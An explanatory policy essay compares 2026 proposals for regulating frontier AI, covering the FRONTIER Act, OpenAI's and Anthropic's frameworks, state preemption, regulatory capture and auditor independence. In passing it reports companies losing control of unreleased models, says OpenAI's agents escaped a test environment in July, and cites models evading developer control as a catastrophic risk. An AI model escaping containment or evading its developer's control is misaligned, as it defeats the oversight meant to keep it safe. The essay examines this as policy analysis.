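In *Americans for Responsible Innovation's FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is mostly right. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident, but an employee who saw the company ignore its framework would have no special channel for reporting it, and the bill doesn't forbid retaliation.

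### Which state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the June draft had a broader ban on state rules about how companies build models, which would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The ban in the July bill has no end date.

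The bill would also override state duties as soon as it became law, leaving a gap before the federal ones begin. If it became law on 1 February 2027, California could no longer enforce S.B. 53's framework and reporting duties from that day. The federal channel for reporting incidents might not open until 31 July, and large developers would not need a federal framework until February 2028. Verifiers would come later still, because companies would have a year to hire one after the first suitable verifier gets its licence. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

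The bill would also create a second, permanent gap, because its federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, while its ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller developer's model turned out to be dangerous, the bill would give federal officials no power over it and would stop states from requiring safety reports about it.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The bill would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

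Under this version, federal law would set a minimum. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the July bill's, but federal law would override California's weaker 15-day deadline. California's whistleblower protections would remain. Courts might have to compare some laws clause by clause, since a state's law could be stricter than federal law on audits but laxer on reporting.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be better able to insist on Trahan's terms, but President Trump can veto any bill they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory frameworks, and predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

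### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, would expand the government's role in testing but leave release decisions to developers. It proposes that CAISI, once it has enough staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

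This design would let CAISI use classified intelligence about the weapons that hostile states and terrorists are trying to build. No private tester can match that knowledge. The design also avoids giving one agency control over which AI models people may use, a power that an administration could abuse against companies it dislikes.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and found that the deadline was its weakest point. If CAISI doesn't finish in time because it lacks people or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI has the most work. Khan suggests more funding, or a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

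Suppose CAISI can properly test ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. Five models are released without a finished evaluation, and they may well be the hardest ones to assess. Under Khan's alternative, those five would be released late instead, so companies would have a reason to lobby for more CAISI funding.

Publishing the findings does put some pressure on a developer, and OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks these measures are enough for most risks but not for the worst, because a lawsuit can't undo a pandemic. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the override could take effect quickly while the testing methods, certified assessors and definitions take years, the same timing problem that the FRONTIER Act has.

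### Power to block a release

A week later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that officials be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also proposed fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the results, secure their weights and hire an independent evaluator.

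Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Six weeks later, the FRONTIER Act included emergency orders.

A fine after a catastrophe comes too late, which is the argument for a veto, but officials would have to base that veto on immature tests. In its full framework, Anthropic (2026) itself calls frontier AI evaluation a young discipline. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 40 of them but also wrongly fails 95 of the 950 safe ones. If officials blocked every model that failed, they would block 135 models, and about 70% of those would be safe.

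Even so, blocking could be the right policy. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the blocks prevent 4,000 units of harm and cause 95. This calculation assumes that wrongly blocking a model does little harm, so blocks must be short and companies must be able to appeal quickly. A block that lasted two years because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it would do far more harm.

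Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, but it is narrower in several ways. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. In June, the company had also listed the automation of AI research as a catastrophic risk.

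The draft also makes the block harder to impose. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other agency could act. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies against political misuse of the power, and Anthropic has good reason to want this after June. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh disputed test results quickly. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and justify the order afterwards, which is safer if the danger is real.

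Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Whether this breaks the June condition depends on how one compares the draft's narrow power to block with the state disclosure rules it would replace. After criticism, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is stronger than the Act in one respect, because it protects whistleblowers.

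### Standards written by government

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate asking for the government, "not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and signed it along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others. They also ask for compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before both internal use and release, and a federal minimum that states can exceed.

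Their argument rests on the summer's incidents, in which companies lost control of unreleased models and were not fully open about it. Neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether the companies were following their own commitments. A standard from a public agency would apply equally to careful and careless companies, and voters could hold somebody responsible for it.

It is hard to know what the rules should say. The signatories set out a minimum for legislation and leave the standards to others. Because testing is so immature, an agency might end up requiring a management plan, which would make its rules similar to the FRONTIER Act. The agency could begin with better-understood subjects, such as protecting model weights from theft, restricting what agents can reach during tests, and keeping records. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, so even a fairly basic standard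 for such environments might have helped.

### One failed test under five designs

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 April. On 1 March its staff find that the model can guide a novice through most steps of making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get round its safeguards. The managers believe a quick repair will be enough and keep the release date. The table assumes that each design is fully in operation.

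| Design | Who outside the company learns of the failure | Who can stop the release | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary review and existing law | CAISI, if the company shares the result or the model | The company; officials only if another law fits | No deadline for telling anyone; officials could then act within hours |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, when it asks for the results, and then the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | Within 72 hours of the verifier's conclusion, the department must hear; an order can follow the same day |
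| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, through its own test, and later the public | Only the company | Before 1 April if CAISI meets its deadline, but the release can go ahead anyway |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, the government and the public | The government; under the October draft, a federal judge | Under the draft, 72 hours for the evaluator's report, then however long the judge takes |
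| Coalition letter | An independent auditor | Whoever enforces the standard | At once, if a standard forbids releasing a model that fails; the letter sets no deadlines |

Under the voluntary system, the company might tell nobody about the problem. Executive Order 14409 covers hacking, not biology. If CAISI found the problem in its own tests, it would have to rely on persuasion.

The FRONTIER Act could work quickly. If the verifier saw the results on 4 March and concluded on 10 March that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary by 13 March. An order served that day could last until 27 April, and the Secretary could replace it with a renewable 90-day order. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

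But the bill doesn't require the company to tell anyone when a model fails a test. A failed test isn't a critical safety incident, and the verifier gets records "upon request". If the verifier didn't ask until its half-yearly assessment in May, officials might first learn of the failure from the report that the company must publish with the model on 1 April. Congress could close this gap by requiring companies to tell their verifier about any serious test failure within a few days.

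The meaning of "imminent" is also somewhat unclear. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this means the risk must be present but the harm can be months away, so the Secretary could act before 1 April. A judge applying Anthropic's draft might interpret "imminent" more strictly and wait for evidence that someone was about to misuse the model.

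In OpenAI's design, the government is certain to examine the model if CAISI has enough capacity, but it can't block the model's release. CAISI's warning would become public, and few companies would want to release a model after the government said it could help someone make a virus. But a company that expected a rival to release a similar model within weeks might still release its own.

The coalition's approach would give the clearest answer if the agency had foreseen this danger and chosen a good test, because the release would be illegal and no official would need the courage to intervene. But if the agency had written its standard two years earlier around a different test, the model might pass.

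### Who shapes the rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Industries can do this because they out-lobby consumers, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

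AI companies that ask for rules invite the suspicion that they want to protect their own position. Axios expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Compliance can favour large companies. If audits, reports and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

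Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it exempts small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which will never train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but a weaker one for the few that might challenge the leaders. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. The tiers reduce this burden, because a new company that trains a frontier model only has to file reports until its revenue and spending grow.

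The tiers may even be too lenient. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so one that spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years would not need a verifier. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that reached either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Its compute threshold is also ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. CSIS's estimates from May put no Anthropic model above 10²⁶, so the lower threshold would more clearly include Anthropic. That counts somewhat against the theory that it wrote the rules only to burden others.

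The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But if better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, neither Commerce nor the states could cover it until Congress changed the law.

Capture can also make rules too weak, and so far there is more evidence of this in AI. Companies fought S.B. 1047, and the laws that followed required less of them. Companies may next be able to weaken the rules when officials choose the tests. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with the companies to develop ways to measure how much AI contributes to its own development, partly using data the companies supply. Khan points out that whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that depends on the industry's own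 tests in effect lets the industry regulate itself.

Regulators can't avoid consulting the companies, because most of the experts work there. Khan would have the agency publish its methods, let independent scientists check them, and make the final decision itself. Regulators can't avoid hiring from the companies either, so it's important to have rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can return to industry. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. For AI, some of the information would be too sensitive to share widely, but a few members of these groups with security clearances could see it.

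### Can a paid auditor be independent?

In most of these designs, a company pays the people who check it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft both forbid fees that depend on the result. But verifiers could still fear losing a client, especially in a market with only five or six large customers. For example, a verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some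 of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model's safety. But the experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor can matter a great deal, even when the auditor is legally independent.

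Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that no developer could seek out a lenient one. CNA's account of the October draft mentions a register of evaluators but not a system for assigning them. The FRONTIER Act lets companies choose their verifiers, but the Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. The Act also requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

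In one way, the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers less reason to be careful. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the verifier that approved the model unless they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence. But without some protection, most organisations might refuse the job, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt them.

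Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments use them when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI could assess them directly, with better access to classified information and no fee income at stake. It would need money and staff, and the June draft of the House bill would have authorised $100 million a year, about what the nuclear industry's inspectorate spent in 2010. But government assessors work for an administration that may want a favoured company's model released or a critic's model delayed. Private verifiers could do the regular assessments, while CAISI assigns them to companies and repeats some of the tests itself.
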